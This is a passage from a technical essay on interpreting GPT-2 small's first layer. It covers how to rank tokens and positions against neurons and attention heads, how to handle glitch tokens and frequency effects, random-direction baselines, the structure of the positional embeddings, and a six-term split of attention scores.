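where $\theta$ is the angle between them. If $v$ is 20% longer than $u$, a cosine above 0.83 is enough.

"BuyableInstoreAndOnline", which seems to come from a bridal shop's web pages, often ranked first. Its embedding is among the 20 longest in the vocabulary, so it could outrank an ordinary token even for a neuron whose weights exactly matched that token's embedding. Ranking by cosine would put the matching token first, since no other token can have a higher cosine with the neuron's weights.

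Token frequency still affects the ranking after the effect of embedding length is removed. For each first-layer attention head, Kamoda and colleagues took the part of the read direction that stays the same for every query. They compared each token's scaled response to this part with the token's count in OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. The rank correlation was −0.68 for head 7 and −0.31 for head 1, so rare tokens tended to score higher even after LayerNorm. They suggest that properties of the embeddings other than length carry something like a token's informativeness.

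The informal study found that coordinate 138 of the embedding may store token frequency. Its value tends to be higher for common tokens, and in many layers the LayerNorm before the MLP has an unusually large gain for it. Folding multiplies a neuron's weight on this coordinate by that gain, so even a modest stored weight can shift the whole ranking toward common or rare tokens.

Correcting for frequency automatically would be a mistake, because a frequency trend that remains after scaling is part of what the component responds to. An analyst can measure this trend by correlating the scaled responses with the logarithm of each token's count. If the correlation is strong, ranking the tokens again by their residuals from the fitted trend will show whether the neuron also responds selectively to particular words.

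### Glitch tokens

Some vocabulary entries hardly occurred in GPT-2's training text. The tokenizer creates an entry for any string that is frequent enough in the text used to build it, which may differ from the text the model is trained on. The informal study cites oddly specific entries from the mobile game Puzzle & Dragons and the Nature Conservancy's website as a reason to suspect such a mismatch. Researchers call under-trained entries glitch tokens because they can make a model behave strangely.

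When Avrahamy and colleagues searched for directions with high kurtosis, they often found glitch tokens instead of meaningful groups of words, because the embeddings of glitch tokens have extreme lengths. They solved this by excluding known glitch tokens from the start.

Finding them is harder. *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (2026) describes a screening tool that flags a token if its embedding is among the shortest 1% of the vocabulary, or if it points in nearly the same direction as the average of known unused tokens. The length rule works poorly for GPT-2. The shortest 1% is about 500 tokens, which may include some of the most common ones, and the rule misses "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" because its embedding is among the longest.

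The rule about direction looks more promising. The informal study found that the embeddings of many fragments of machine-readable text lie close together and have almost the same length. GPT-2 uses the same embedding table for input and output, which could explain this. Training lowers the output score of every token that doesn't come next, so the embeddings of tokens that never occur all receive similar updates and may end up in the same place.

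This rule needs examples of unused tokens. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), Sander Land and Max Bartolo's work on detecting under-trained tokens, notes that for models with a shared embedding table, these examples must be chosen by hand. Land and Bartolo also found a noisy relationship between their indicators and the model's behaviour, so marking suspicious tokens in a neuron ranking seems better than deleting them. A neuron could really respond to scraps of HTML, and deleting those tokens would hide its trigger.

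### Weighting by corpus frequency

A plain ranking gives every vocabulary entry one line, however often it occurs. To find out which tokens account for most of a neuron's activity on ordinary text, one can multiply each token's estimated activation by its frequency $f_t$:

$$\text{contribution}_t = f_t \cdot \mathrm{GELU}(z_t).$$

Suppose one token produces an activation of 3 but occurs once in ten million tokens, while another produces 0.3 and occurs once in a hundred. The second contributes 10,000 times as much to the total activation, although it may be far down a list ranked by activation alone.

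In the weighted list, the most common words and punctuation marks can fill the top because of their frequency, even when they barely activate the neuron. The plain list is better for finding the strongest triggers, while the weighted list is better for predicting when the neuron will be active. A simple compromise is to keep the plain ranking but leave out tokens that occur fewer than, say, 100 times in the corpus.

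Counting tokens takes little compute because it requires a corpus but no run of the model. The counts are approximate because OpenWebText differs from GPT-2's training data. Even without a corpus, a token's place in the vocabulary roughly indicates its frequency, since the tokenizer adds common merges first.

### How much of a neuron's weights can tokens account for?

A ranking shows which tokens match a neuron best, but the best matches could still be poor. Knittel and colleagues measured how closely simple sums of token embeddings could reproduce a neuron's weight vector. For each first-layer neuron, they collected the tokens whose embeddings were most similar to its input weights. They went through these in order of similarity, adding an embedding to the sum whenever doing so raised the sum's cosine similarity to the weights.

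They discarded any embedding whose own cosine with the weights was below 0.05. They kept an embedding with a cosine between 0.05 and 0.1 only if it raised the cosine of the whole sum by more than 0.04. They gave every embedding in the sum a coefficient of one, because enough nearly orthogonal vectors can reproduce any vector if the coefficients can be chosen freely.

The sums reached a cosine of at least 0.5 for more than 80% of first-layer neurons and at least 0.3 for more than 95%. Neuron 186, with its verbs of speaking, reached 0.63. Neuron 12 reached 0.61 with a less coherent list that includes "CNN", "Cold", "NBC", "lying" and "TRUMP". Knittel and colleagues interpret this neuron as responding to tokens that include the names of major news outlets.

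For two other neurons, they compared their lists with descriptions on Neuronpedia, a website that collects explanations of model components. Neuron 1844 had a list of mostly male first names and a cosine of 0.69, and Neuronpedia describes it as "first names of people". Neuron 20 had a list of tokens related to maintaining something and a cosine of 0.73, and its list also fits its Neuronpedia description. The agreement is encouraging, but two chosen examples can't show how often the methods agree.

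The percentages include matches with the output vectors of attention heads as well as token embeddings, so tokens alone might explain a smaller share. A cosine of 0.5 means that only 25% of the weight vector's squared length lies along the sum, because that share is the square of the cosine. Neuron 186's cosine of 0.63 gives about 40%, and the rest lies outside the direction of its list.

### What would a random direction show?

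Knittel and colleagues do not report how well their procedure does on random directions, so it is unclear how impressive a cosine of 0.5 is. A rough calculation suggests that chance could produce high values. If all 50,257 embeddings pointed in independent random directions, their cosines with any fixed direction would be roughly normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036. About 140 tokens would exceed 0.1, and the highest cosine would be about 0.15.

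Now add up the best $k$ embeddings, each scaled to length one, and let $c$ be their average cosine with the direction. Their components along the direction add up to $kc$. The remaining parts point in random directions, so their squared length grows only like $k$. The cosine of the sum with the direction is then approximately

$$\frac{kc}{\sqrt{k + (kc)^2}}.$$

For the best 20 tokens, $c$ is about 0.13 and the result is 0.50. The best 40 give 0.62, and all 140 tokens above the 0.1 threshold give 0.80. In this idealised vocabulary, a direction with no meaning would do better than any of the neurons described above. Giving every embedding a weight of one doesn't prevent this, because choosing 20 tokens out of 50,257 still leaves a lot of freedom.

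The baseline for GPT-2's actual embeddings is probably lower, because they share a large average component and related words form clusters. Parts that are independent in the calculation therefore partly line up in the real embeddings, which makes the sum longer without bringing it closer to a random direction. The only way to find out how much lower the baseline is would be to run the same search on random vectors. Until someone does this, the 80% figure alone isn't enough to conclude that GPT-2 builds its first-layer neurons out of token embeddings.

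Dar and colleagues found similar evidence using 300 random vectors. They scored the vocabulary against each vector and kept only the 1,000 highest scores. The dot products between pairs of vectors, estimated from these shortened lists, had a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the true dot products. Token scores thus preserve much of the information about a vector even when the vector has nothing to do with tokens.

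The same caution applies to small individual cosines. Knittel and colleagues mention a cosine of 0.07 between the token "Greenwald" and neuron 12 (apparently its output weights), and speculate that the model overfitted to news about the journalist Glenn Greenwald and the US election. If the directions were random and independent, about 1,300 tokens would reach 0.07.

The cosine doesn't measure whether the tokens share a theme. Words with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so a random direction that happens to match "remarked" will often match "commented" too. Neuron 186's four verbs of speaking are therefore less surprising than they would be if the tokens were independent. To judge a theme fairly, an analyst could mix lists from real neurons with lists from random directions and have people name the themes without knowing which lists are which.

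Uniformly random directions may also be too weak a control. The informal study found that GPT-2's position embeddings are concentrated in a distinct group of coordinates, where most token embeddings vary little. A neuron that puts little weight on those coordinates could match tokens better than a uniformly random direction, whatever it detects. A stricter control would draw directions with the same means and covariances as the weights of real first-layer neurons.

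## Reading the response to each position

An analyst should plot the positional-embedding kernel in order, from position 0 to position 1,023, before sorting it. Neighbouring positions have similar embeddings, so their responses are similar too. The responses at positions $i$ and $i+1$ differ by

$$(W_{pos}[i+1]-W_{pos}[i])\cdot w,$$

which is at most the distance between the two embeddings times the length of $w$. For example, two embeddings of length $C$ with a cosine of 0.99 are only about $0.14\,C$ apart.

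GPT-2's smooth curves are a result of training, since nothing in the architecture forces neighbouring positions to be similar. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026), a review of how models represent word order, notes that a learned table puts no constraint on how adjacent rows differ.

Because the curves are smooth, the top of a sorted list is mostly neighbouring positions. Suppose the ten highest positions for a neuron are 604 to 613. The curve could have a single peak there. It could also have a second, slightly lower peak around position 96, or a plateau from 500 to 700 on which these ten positions are barely higher than the rest. If the curve rises steadily, the top ten are the last ten positions, and a reader could wrongly conclude from the list that only the end of the text matters.

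### How high is high?

Rearranging the formula for a first-layer neuron shows what the curve does. The pre-activation is above zero when

$$W_E[t]\cdot w \;>\; -\,W_{pos}[i]\cdot w \;-\; a\cdot w \;-\; b\,s.$$

The position response shifts the threshold a token must pass. A rising slope lowers the threshold steadily, so more tokens activate the neuron late in the text. If the curve is a wave, a token that just misses the threshold at one position may pass it a few hundred positions later. A plateau with steep sides marks a range of positions where the neuron is much easier to activate. If the curve is flat, the analyst can ignore position.

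How much the curve matters depends on its height, and a natural unit for that is the standard deviation of the token responses. It is better to compute the standard deviation over running text than over the vocabulary, where rare tokens with long embeddings widen the spread. Position hardly matters if the curve varies by a hundredth of a standard deviation, but it largely decides whether the neuron is active if the curve varies by ten standard deviations.

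A wave of intermediate height, no higher than the ordinary spread of token responses, can greatly change how many tokens activate a rarely active neuron. Suppose the token responses follow a normal distribution and, at an average position, a token's response has to be at least two standard deviations above the mean to activate the neuron. About 2.3% of tokens meet that threshold. Now add a wave that raises the response by one standard deviation at its peaks and lowers it by one at its troughs. About 16% of tokens activate the neuron at the peaks and only 0.13% at the troughs, a difference of more than a hundredfold.

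It therefore helps to plot, for each position, the share of corpus tokens whose estimated pre-activation is above zero. This second curve still relies on an average attention term, but one can check its predictions by running the model.

### The line and the wave

In the informal attempt to reverse-engineer GPT-2 small's first layer, the analyst plotted each of the 768 coordinates of $W_{pos}$ against position and examined the 60 with the largest values overall. Some were close to straight lines, with slopes of similar size. The others were waves that repeated every 512 positions, half the context window, with their peaks spread almost evenly over the cycle. The waves consisted of nearly straight sections, so they looked more like zigzags than sine curves. Some coordinates behaved completely differently over about the first ten positions.

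These shapes carry over to every read direction, because a positional-embedding kernel is a weighted sum of the coordinate curves. A sum of straight lines is a straight line, and a sum of sine waves with the same period is another sine wave with that period. Away from the two ends of the window, a typical kernel should therefore look roughly like

$$W_{pos}[i]\cdot w \;\approx\; \alpha + \beta i + A\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi (i-m)}{512}\right),$$

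where $\beta$ is the slope, $A$ is the height of the wave and $m$ is the position of one of its peaks. An analyst can fit these numbers by ordinary regression, leaving out the first ten positions and the last one. A poor fit means that the neuron reads some less prominent part of the table, and then the curve itself needs a closer look.

The formula also shows how smooth terms can combine to make a neuron active over only one range of positions. A wave alone has two equal peaks in the window. Adding a slope makes one peak higher, and a bias that sets the threshold between their heights leaves the neuron active only around the higher peak.

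Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, found the same structure using principal component analysis, which identifies the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Three directions accounted for 90% of the variance of GPT-2 small's position embeddings, and the embeddings formed a helix in those three dimensions. A line and a wave should produce this shape, because two waves with different phases trace a circle and the linear part stretches it into a coil. A wave with a period of half the window gives the coil two turns.

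Some of the remaining 10% of the variance is structured. A separate informal analysis found that capturing the table very well takes about 30 directions, and that the most important ones trace sine waves of several frequencies. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) describes a clear position pattern in every pair of the top six principal components of vectors from GPT-2's intermediate layers, which suggests that the pattern persists well past the first layer.

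Kamoda and colleagues also found the line and the wave, but by calculating how position contributes to attention scores in the first layer rather than by plotting coordinates. One contribution depends only on the earlier token's position and rises almost linearly over most of the window. They compare it to ALiBi, a scheme that penalises attention in proportion to distance. Another contribution depends on both tokens' positions and rises and falls in a pattern they liken to the fixed sine waves in the original Transformer.

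The two analyses support each other. The coordinate plots show the positional information GPT-2 stores, whether or not any component uses it, while the attention scores show what the heads use. The neurons may use position differently.

The reverse-engineering analyst guessed that GPT-2 stores two simple shapes so many times because of dropout, which randomly deletes 10% of the entries in the starting vector during training. With dozens of copies, the position can still be recovered after these deletions. The curves are also balanced between positive and negative values at any position, so deleting a few entries shifts LayerNorm's mean less. The analyst did not test this explanation.

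Other models with learned tables have different curves. Yedidia found a clear helix in eight of nine GPT-2 models, all except OpenAI's largest. The helix had more turns and was less regular in the five models that Stanford researchers had trained. In *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, Luo and Love (2025) compared position embeddings by their cosine similarity at each distance. The similarity oscillated in every size of GPT-2, but in the OPT family only the 350-million-parameter model had a similar pattern. Two models with GPT-2's architecture that were trained on Python code had different patterns.

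Luo and Love doubt that the waves reflect structure in language, because the peaks fall at different distances in different models. They leave open whether the waves are useful or an accident of training. Some learned position tables don't even have a few dominant directions. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) reports a text encoder with an ordinary learned table in which the top two components held only 23.4% of the variance. In a version that kept position in 48 separate coordinates, the top two held 94.1%. The half-window period is therefore specific to OpenAI's GPT-2 weights, and anyone who works with a retrained copy should plot its position table first.

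### The first and last positions

Position 0 has by far the longest embedding, which affects every token that occurs there. Token and position embeddings are nearly at right angles. *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere* (Gibson, 2025) reports a maximum cosine of 0.15 between them, for a glitch token. If we ignore attention, the squared length of a token embedding plus a position embedding is therefore close to the sum of their squared lengths.

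In an invented example, a token embedding has length 4 and position embeddings have length 3, except at position 0, where the length is 10. At an ordinary position the sum has length $\sqrt{16+9}=5$, and the token supplies 64% of the squared length. At position 0 the sum has length $\sqrt{16+100}\approx 10.8$, and the token supplies only 14%. LayerNorm brings both sums to the same size, so the token's response at position 0 is less than half its response elsewhere. A token that reliably activates a neuron in the middle of a text may therefore not activate it as the first word.

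Kamoda and colleagues suggest that the first position's long embedding helps its token receive attention. Many heads give most of their attention to the first token when no other token is relevant, and researchers call such a token an attention sink. The position contributes a negative number to the first token's score, so dividing by a large scale raises the score toward zero. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) reports that the first position remains unusual in layers 4 to 11, where its keys align with the heads' query biases while other positions' keys tend to point the other way.

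Analysts often put the end-of-text marker at position 0, which makes it hard to tell from activations whether a neuron responds to the marker or to the position. In one of their retrained models, Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 neurons that respond to the beginning of the sequence. Embedding responses help here because the analyst can score the marker and the position separately.

The other early positions are also unusual, though none has exceptional variance. The coordinate curves behave oddly for about ten positions, and Yedidia found that the helix became much cleaner without the first 100. The early embeddings seem to differ mainly in direction, which places them further apart from one another. GPT-2 can therefore distinguish position 3 from position 4 more easily than position 603 from position 604.

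The last position, 1,023, is also an outlier, with unusually low variance. Yedidia had no explanation for this, but Kamoda and colleagues suspect that training barely changed its embedding. The model had no next token to predict there during training, and earlier positions can't attend to it. A high or low response at this position is therefore not evidence of the neuron's function.

Between the two ends of the context window, Gibson found that position embeddings vary only moderately in length after the first 100 positions in GPT-2 small, medium and large, and argues that this helps the model. If every position embedding has about the same length, LayerNorm divides a given token's response by about the same amount wherever the token occurs, so position interferes less with what the token contributes. The analyst can then also use one ranking of the vocabulary for most of the window.

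### Do tokens and positions share coordinates?

GPT-2 keeps position in its own group of coordinates, so the token and position embeddings remain largely separable after they are added. The reverse-engineering analysis found that the roughly 50 coordinates with the most position information lie almost entirely within the 100 directions along which token embeddings vary least.

The analyst then tested how much the remaining overlap matters by setting entries of the embeddings to zero. The analyst ranked the 768 coordinates by the overall size of their values in $W_{pos}$, chose a cutoff $k$, and measured GPT-2's loss, its average error in predicting the next token.

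One version of the test kept the position embeddings only in the top $k$ coordinates and zeroed their other entries. The loss fell as $k$ grew, and from about 60 coordinates onward it was nearly the same as the unmodified model's. A second version removed the token embeddings from the top $k$ coordinates and left the position embeddings alone. The loss then rose as $k$ grew, with an exception at small cutoffs. A third version combined both changes, so that no coordinate held both kinds of information, and the loss changed by close to the sum of the two separate effects. The analyst concluded that about 55 coordinates are for position and about 670 for tokens, while some 40 in between contain a little of both and matter little to the loss.

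The most surprising result is the exception at small cutoffs, where the loss went down when the analyst removed token information from the top 30 or so coordinates. Training should already have made this improvement, since it only involves setting some weights to zero.

The proposed explanation is that GPT-2 uses $W_E$ for both input and output. A token's entries in the position coordinates add noise to the position at the input, but they help score the next token at the output, where there is little reason to reserve those coordinates for position. Each entry must have the same value in both uses, so training makes these entries small but not zero. The analyst zeroed them only in the input copy, which produced a model with separate input and output tables. Training could not have produced that model because the architecture ties the two tables together.

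This fits the result, though nobody seems to have tested it directly. One test would be to repeat the experiment on a model with separately learned input and output tables, where the improvement should disappear. The loss is also a coarse measure, since a few neurons could depend on the deleted entries even if deleting them barely changes the average. The analyst can check a particular neuron by zeroing the same entries and recomputing both kernels.

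The separation also provides a quick test of whether a neuron responds to position. The test measures what share of the prepared read direction's squared length falls on the 60 main position coordinates. For a random direction, this share would be about 8% (60 out of 768). A much higher share is a reason to look closely at the position curve.

Most first-layer neurons may depend little on position. The informal analysis mentioned above compared the first MLP's input weights, taken as a whole, with both embedding tables. The weights lined up well with the main token directions and poorly with the main position directions. The write-up doesn't mention folding in LayerNorm's gain, which could change the result. A summary of 3,072 neurons could also miss a few that depend heavily on position.

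### Positional neurons

Such neurons do exist. Voita and colleagues came across them in 2023 while studying neurons that never activate. Some neurons in the OPT models were active only at the first few positions, whatever the text. To search for more, they recorded how often each neuron was active at each of 2,048 positions in Wikipedia articles, mathematics problems and code. They then calculated the mutual information between activity and position,

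$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[f_i\log\frac{f_i}{f} + (1-f_i)\log\frac{1-f_i}{1-f}\right],$$

where $T$ is the number of positions, $f_i$ is the share of texts in which the neuron is active at position $i$, and $f$ is the average of these shares. The result is zero if the neuron is equally active everywhere. They called a neuron positional if it exceeded 0.05.

That cutoff can pass neurons whose activity depends heavily on the tokens and reject neurons whose activity depends only on position. With natural logarithms, a neuron that is active 10% of the time in the first half of the window and 40% of the time in the second half scores 0.06 and passes. A neuron that is active at the first ten positions and nowhere else scores only 0.03 and fails.

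Some of the neurons that passed switched on and off several times along the window. Others were active only before or after a certain point, and some had weaker preferences. The clearest case was a set of ten neurons in the second layer of the smallest model, which has 125 million parameters. Their ranges of active positions were similar but each was shifted relative to the next, so together they covered the whole window and none was redundant. A later layer could compute a token's approximate position from which of the ten are active.

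These oscillating neurons were common in the smaller OPT models and absent from the largest ones, which had only broader patterns. In a 125-million-parameter model that Voita and colleagues trained, they appeared only between 150,000 and 300,000 training batches. A copy trained without position embeddings still developed positional neurons, though no oscillating ones. A neuron can therefore get position information through attention, so a flat positional-embedding kernel doesn't prove that the neuron ignores position.

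In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues ran the same test on retrained copies of GPT-2 and found positional neurons with various patterns, mostly in the first three layers. This somewhat surprised them, because the position table could have supplied the same information directly. Their copies appear to come from the Stanford family, whose helices have extra turns, so the waves in their neurons may not have the 512-position period of OpenAI's model.

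A later paper, *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs* (2024), examines position in the starting vector itself, the sum of GPT-2 small's token and position embeddings. It describes a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild this vector from a small number of learned directions called features. Only about 50 of the roughly 24,600 features responded to position, and they were almost completely separate from those that responded to tokens. Most of the position features covered a range of neighbouring positions, while each of the first few positions had one or more features to itself.

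Before the autoencoder's activation function, the responses of these features were close to sine waves. Only one stretch of each wave rose above zero, and the function set the rest to zero, which suggests how a wave can become a range. A neuron with a negative bias can turn a smooth kernel into a range in the same way.

The autoencoder was trained on only the first 128 positions, and it failed badly beyond them. Its positional features activated at the wrong positions, and some token features activated when their tokens were absent. A description of a neuron based on short texts could fail in the same way at position 800. A kernel computed from $W_{pos}$ covers the whole context window.

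### Models without a position table

This whole procedure requires a table of position embeddings, which most current language models don't have. As Luo and Love point out, families such as LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek use rotary position embeddings (RoPE) instead. A model of this kind adds nothing to the token embedding. Each attention head rotates its queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position, so the score for positions $i$ and $j$ becomes

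$$q_i^{\top} R(i-j)\, k_j,$$

where the rotation $R$ depends only on the distance between them. There is no $W_{pos}$ to multiply by a neuron's read direction. A first-layer neuron can receive position only through what attention adds to the stream, and that depends on the text.

The Pythia models use rotary encoding and have no positional-embedding table, but their residual stream still carries information about position, so Wang estimated a substitute for the table. Wang ran the model on 32 sequences of 128 tokens, each a start marker followed by random tokens, so that only position varied systematically. Wang then averaged the stream at each position and subtracted the overall mean, which gave one vector per position. An analyst could take the dot product of these vectors with a read direction and plot the result like a positional-embedding kernel. However, the curve would describe average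 behaviour on random text, and only for the first 128 positions and the middle layer where Wang measured the stream.

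## Ranking what an attention head attends to

Unlike a neuron, which has a single read direction, an attention head has a different one for every query, so an analyst has to choose a current token, and usually a position, before ranking the vocabulary. The query's bias contributes a fixed part of that direction, which gives a second ranking that applies to any current token.

### From one query to six terms

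In the first layer, the stream at position $i$ is $x_i = e_i + p_i$, the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. Let $W_Q$ and $W_K$ be a head's query and key matrices, with 768 rows and 64 columns each, after folding in the LayerNorm before attention. The query and its read direction are

$$q_i = \frac{W_Q^{\top} x_i}{s_i} + b_Q, \qquad W_K q_i = \frac{M^{\top} x_i}{s_i} + r,$$

where $M = W_Q W_K^{\top}$ and $r = W_K b_Q$. The first part of the read direction changes with the current token and position. The second part, $r$, is the fixed one. All of a head's read directions lie in the same 64 dimensions, because $W_K$ has only 64 columns. Whatever part of an embedding is at right angles to those dimensions has no effect on where the head attends.

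The keys have a bias $b_K$ too, which adds $q_i\cdot b_K$ to the score of every position the head can attend to. Softmax removes any such constant $c$, since

$$\frac{e^{S_j + c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k + c}} = \frac{e^{S_j}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}.$$

Scores of 3 and 1 give weights of 88% and 12%, and adding 5 to both scores leaves the weights unchanged. Kamoda and colleagues conclude that the key bias is meaningless and drop it. They then substitute $e + p$ for the stream on both the query and key sides, which splits the score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$, before the division by 8, into six terms.

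| Term | Formula | Effect in the first layer |
|---|---|---|
| Token–token | $e_i^{\top} M e_j / (s_i s_j)$ | Favours earlier tokens that suit the current one |
| Position–position | $p_i^{\top} M p_j / (s_i s_j)$ | Adds a wave that is high for nearby positions |
| Position–token | $p_i^{\top} M e_j / (s_i s_j)$ | Shifts the preference between common and rare tokens |
| Token–position | $e_i^{\top} M p_j / (s_i s_j)$ | Makes the preference for recent positions slightly stronger or weaker |
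| Bias–token | $r\cdot e_j / s_j$ | Favours certain tokens whatever the query |
| Bias–position | $r\cdot p_j / s_j$ | Usually favours later positions, almost in a straight line |

Kamoda and colleagues tested how much each term matters by subtracting it from the scores, recomputing the softmax and measuring how far the attention weights moved. The two mixed terms mattered least. The informal attempt to reverse-engineer GPT-2 small's first layer also found that the token–position term matters little, since most current tokens barely change which positions a head favours. In ten of the 12 heads, the position–token term favours common tokens early in the text and rare ones late, a pattern the analyst could not explain.

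The bias terms need a query bias, which newer models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2 don't have. Those models can still have preferences that all queries share. If $\mu$ is the average token embedding, the read direction in GPT-2 is

$$W_K q_i = r + \frac{M^{\top}\mu}{s_i} + \frac{M^{\top}(e_i - \mu + p_i)}{s_i}.$$

The second part is nearly the same for every query, although the six-term split counts it under token–token. A ranking by $r$ alone can therefore be misleading. In head 7, the reverse-engineering analyst found that the token " in" gets a high token–token score from every query token, 15.2 on average, but the bias–token term more than cancels this preference. In heads 0, 2, 8 and 11, the second part and the bias–token term also tend to cancel. Adding the two before sorting shows what a head favours in general.

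### The ranking for "iens"

GPT-2 splits " sapiens" into " sap" and "iens". Because "iens" can end more than one word, the model must combine it with the earlier piece to identify the word. Kamoda and colleagues call joining such pieces detokenization. They fixed "iens" as the current token and computed the token–token term against all 50,257 vocabulary entries in each head. In heads 4 and 7, " sap" ranked first. " Sap" ranked third in head 4. In head 7, "Al" and " al", which form "Aliens" and " aliens", ranked second and fifth.

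The same calculation recovers names and phrases. For " Einstein", head 7 ranks " Albert" first. For " Korea", heads 4 and 7 rank " North" first, and head 7 ranks " South" third. For " chloride", head 7's top eight include " aluminum", " copper", " vinyl", " sodium" and " platinum". Kamoda and colleagues selected these examples because they support detokenization, so they don't show how good a typical list is.

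The exact order near the top is also less certain than it looks. Kamoda and colleagues give two rankings of head 7 for " Jackson". One begins with " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael", and the other with " Michael", " Peter" and "Michael". They don't explain the difference. Ranks don't show the gaps between scores, so an analyst should print the scores too.

To rank tokens by everything that depends on them, one can compute the query in full and use its read direction. This adds the position–token and bias–token terms to the token–token term:

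```
# folded weights of one first-layer head; current token t at position i
q = W_Q.T @ (W_E[t] + W_pos[i]) / s_i + b_Q
w = W_K @ q                                     # read direction

token_scores    = W_E @ w / s_token / 8         # 50,257 scores
position_scores = W_pos[:i+1] @ w / s_pos / 8   # current position and earlier
```

Here `s_i` is the exact scale at the current position, while `s_token` and `s_pos` hold approximate scales for each token and each position. To find which tokens the head favours specifically for "iens", one can then subtract each token's average score over many queries. This lowers the rank of tokens that the head favours for every query, while specific partners such as " sap" should stay near the top.

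### Scoring the heads on word pairs

To compare whole heads, Kamoda and colleagues counted how often each pair of tokens occurs side by side in OpenWebText. For each current token, they lowered a threshold through the token–token ranking and recorded the share of observed pairs that scored above it. The area under the curve (AUROC) is 1 if the tokens that precede the current one in the corpus all rank above the others, and about 0.5 if the ranking is unrelated to them. An AUROC of 0.88 roughly means the real preceding token outscores a random vocabulary entry 88% of the time.

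Averaged over all current tokens, head 7 scored highest at 0.88, followed by head 11 at 0.81 and head 6 at 0.79. Head 5 was lowest at 0.29. For "iens" alone, head 7 reached 0.90 and head 1 only 0.57. Kamoda and colleagues explain head 1's poor result with a plot of its token–token scores. The plot has a bright diagonal, which means the head scores a token highest when it is identical to the current one, and attending to an identical token seldom helps to complete a word.

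A preference for identical tokens can't explain head 5's 0.29. A few copies at the top of a list of 50,257 barely affect the area, so if the rest of the list were unrelated to word pairs, it would still be close to 0.5. A lower value means that the tokens that actually come before the current one score below average. Common tokens come before almost everything, so a head will score badly if its token–token term penalises them and well if it favours them, even without matching any particular pair.

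Head 7's general preference for " in" seems to inflate its AUROC, especially since the bias–token term reverses that preference in the model. The specific partners in its lists show that the head also matches particular pairs, but the AUROC doesn't separate this matching from the general preference. One control would be to rescore each head using the pair counts of a different, randomly chosen current token. Any excess over 0.5 would then come from general preferences.

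### Trading token score against distance

The AUROC ignores position, but a good match far back in the text may lose to a poor one nearby. The reverse-engineering analyst gives a simple rule for this trade. In most first-layer heads, position adds a score that falls by about the same amount $\beta$ with each step back. Suppose the tokens at distances $d_1$ and $d_2$ from the current position have token scores $T_1$ and $T_2$. The first gets more attention if

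$$T_1 - T_2 > \beta\,(d_1 - d_2).$$

In head 0, the bias–position term rises by more than 20 between positions 150 and 500, or about 0.06 per position. To get more attention than the current token, a token 100 positions back therefore needs a token score about 6 points higher. The bias–position term far outweighs the wave in the position–position term, which gives positions around 150 an advantage of only about 3 over the most recent ones.

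The current token is the fallback because its distance is zero. In a head that completes words, most of the attention stays close to the current position when no suitable piece comes before it. In a head that matches identical tokens, the current token also matches itself perfectly. In heads 1 and 5, token scores vary far more than position scores, so only the current token and very similar ones get much attention, and position mainly affects how attention is divided between copies of the same token.

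Kamoda and colleagues checked the position terms against real text by averaging the attention from position 500 over OpenWebText. In head 7, the average resembled the prediction from the two purely positional terms, with high attention to the nearest tokens. The prediction failed for head 1. They attribute this failure to the token–token term, which ranged from about −50 to 100 in that head, while the position–position term stayed between −40 and 0 over most of the window.

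### Positional kernels

Gibson's positional kernel, the attention a head would give each earlier position if all tokens were alike, separates position from content in the attention weights themselves. To compute it, Gibson approximates the key at position $j$ as a content part $E_j$ plus a position part $P_j$. With $q$ as the query at the current position, the attention weight is then

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\mathrm{pos}_j\, c_j}{\sum_k \mathrm{pos}_k\, c_k}, \qquad \mathrm{pos}_j = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q\cdot P_j}{8}\right), \qquad c_j = \exp\!\left(\frac{q\cdot E_j}{8}\right).$$

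In an invented example with three positions, the positional kernel is 10%, 30% and 60%, and the content factors $c_j$ are 20, 1 and 1. Their products are 2, 0.3 and 0.6, which normalize to attention weights of 69%, 10% and 21%. The first position gets the most attention despite its small share of the kernel because its content factor is 20 times larger than the others.

Apart from scaling, the head's kernel is the softmax of the positional-embedding kernel for the direction $W_K q$, cut off at the current position. Softmax turns a straight slope into exponential decay. If the score falls by 0.02 with each step back, a token 50 steps further back gets 37% ($e^{-1}$) as much weight.

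Gibson found three types of kernel in GPT-2 small's first layer. Heads 3, 4 and 7 have local kernels, which put most of their weight on about the last five tokens. Heads 5 and 11 have nearly uniform kernels, and the other seven heads have kernels that decay slowly. The kernels depend little on the current token and mostly keep their shape as the current position changes, so one kernel can describe a head fairly well. A simple measure of the kernel's width is $1/\sum_j \mathrm{pos}_j^2$, which equals $m$ for a kernel spread evenly over $m$ positions.

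LayerNorm's scale makes the separation into content and position parts approximate. Gibson's content part is the key that the earlier token would have at the current position $n$. This works well because position embeddings vary only moderately in length after the first 100 positions. The position part is the difference $W_{pos}[j] - W_{pos}[n]$ divided by a typical scale, which can be wrong by about 20% for a given position, depending on the token. Most first-layer heads give most of their attention to the last 50 tokens or so, where the difference is small and a 20% error in it matters little.

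Gibson reports a typical error of about 5%, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and approximate attention weights, across 100 texts from OpenWebText. The test covered six heads (0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10), all with slowly decaying kernels. The 5% figure may not hold for local heads, which concentrate their attention on a few tokens, or for heads that match identical tokens, which have much larger token scores.

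Ranking tokens is harder in models with rotary position encoding, because a head could attend more to one token than another at even positions and less at odd ones. No single ranking of tokens would then describe the head. Gibson looked briefly at the Pythia models and couldn't rule out this kind of behaviour.

### What the twelve heads respond to

The reverse-engineering analyst sorted the first-layer heads by reading their token rankings. For each head, the analyst started with the current tokens whose scores varied most across the vocabulary, reasoning that the head is most selective about what it attends to from those tokens. Some heads were easier to understand by fixing the earlier token and ranking the current ones instead.

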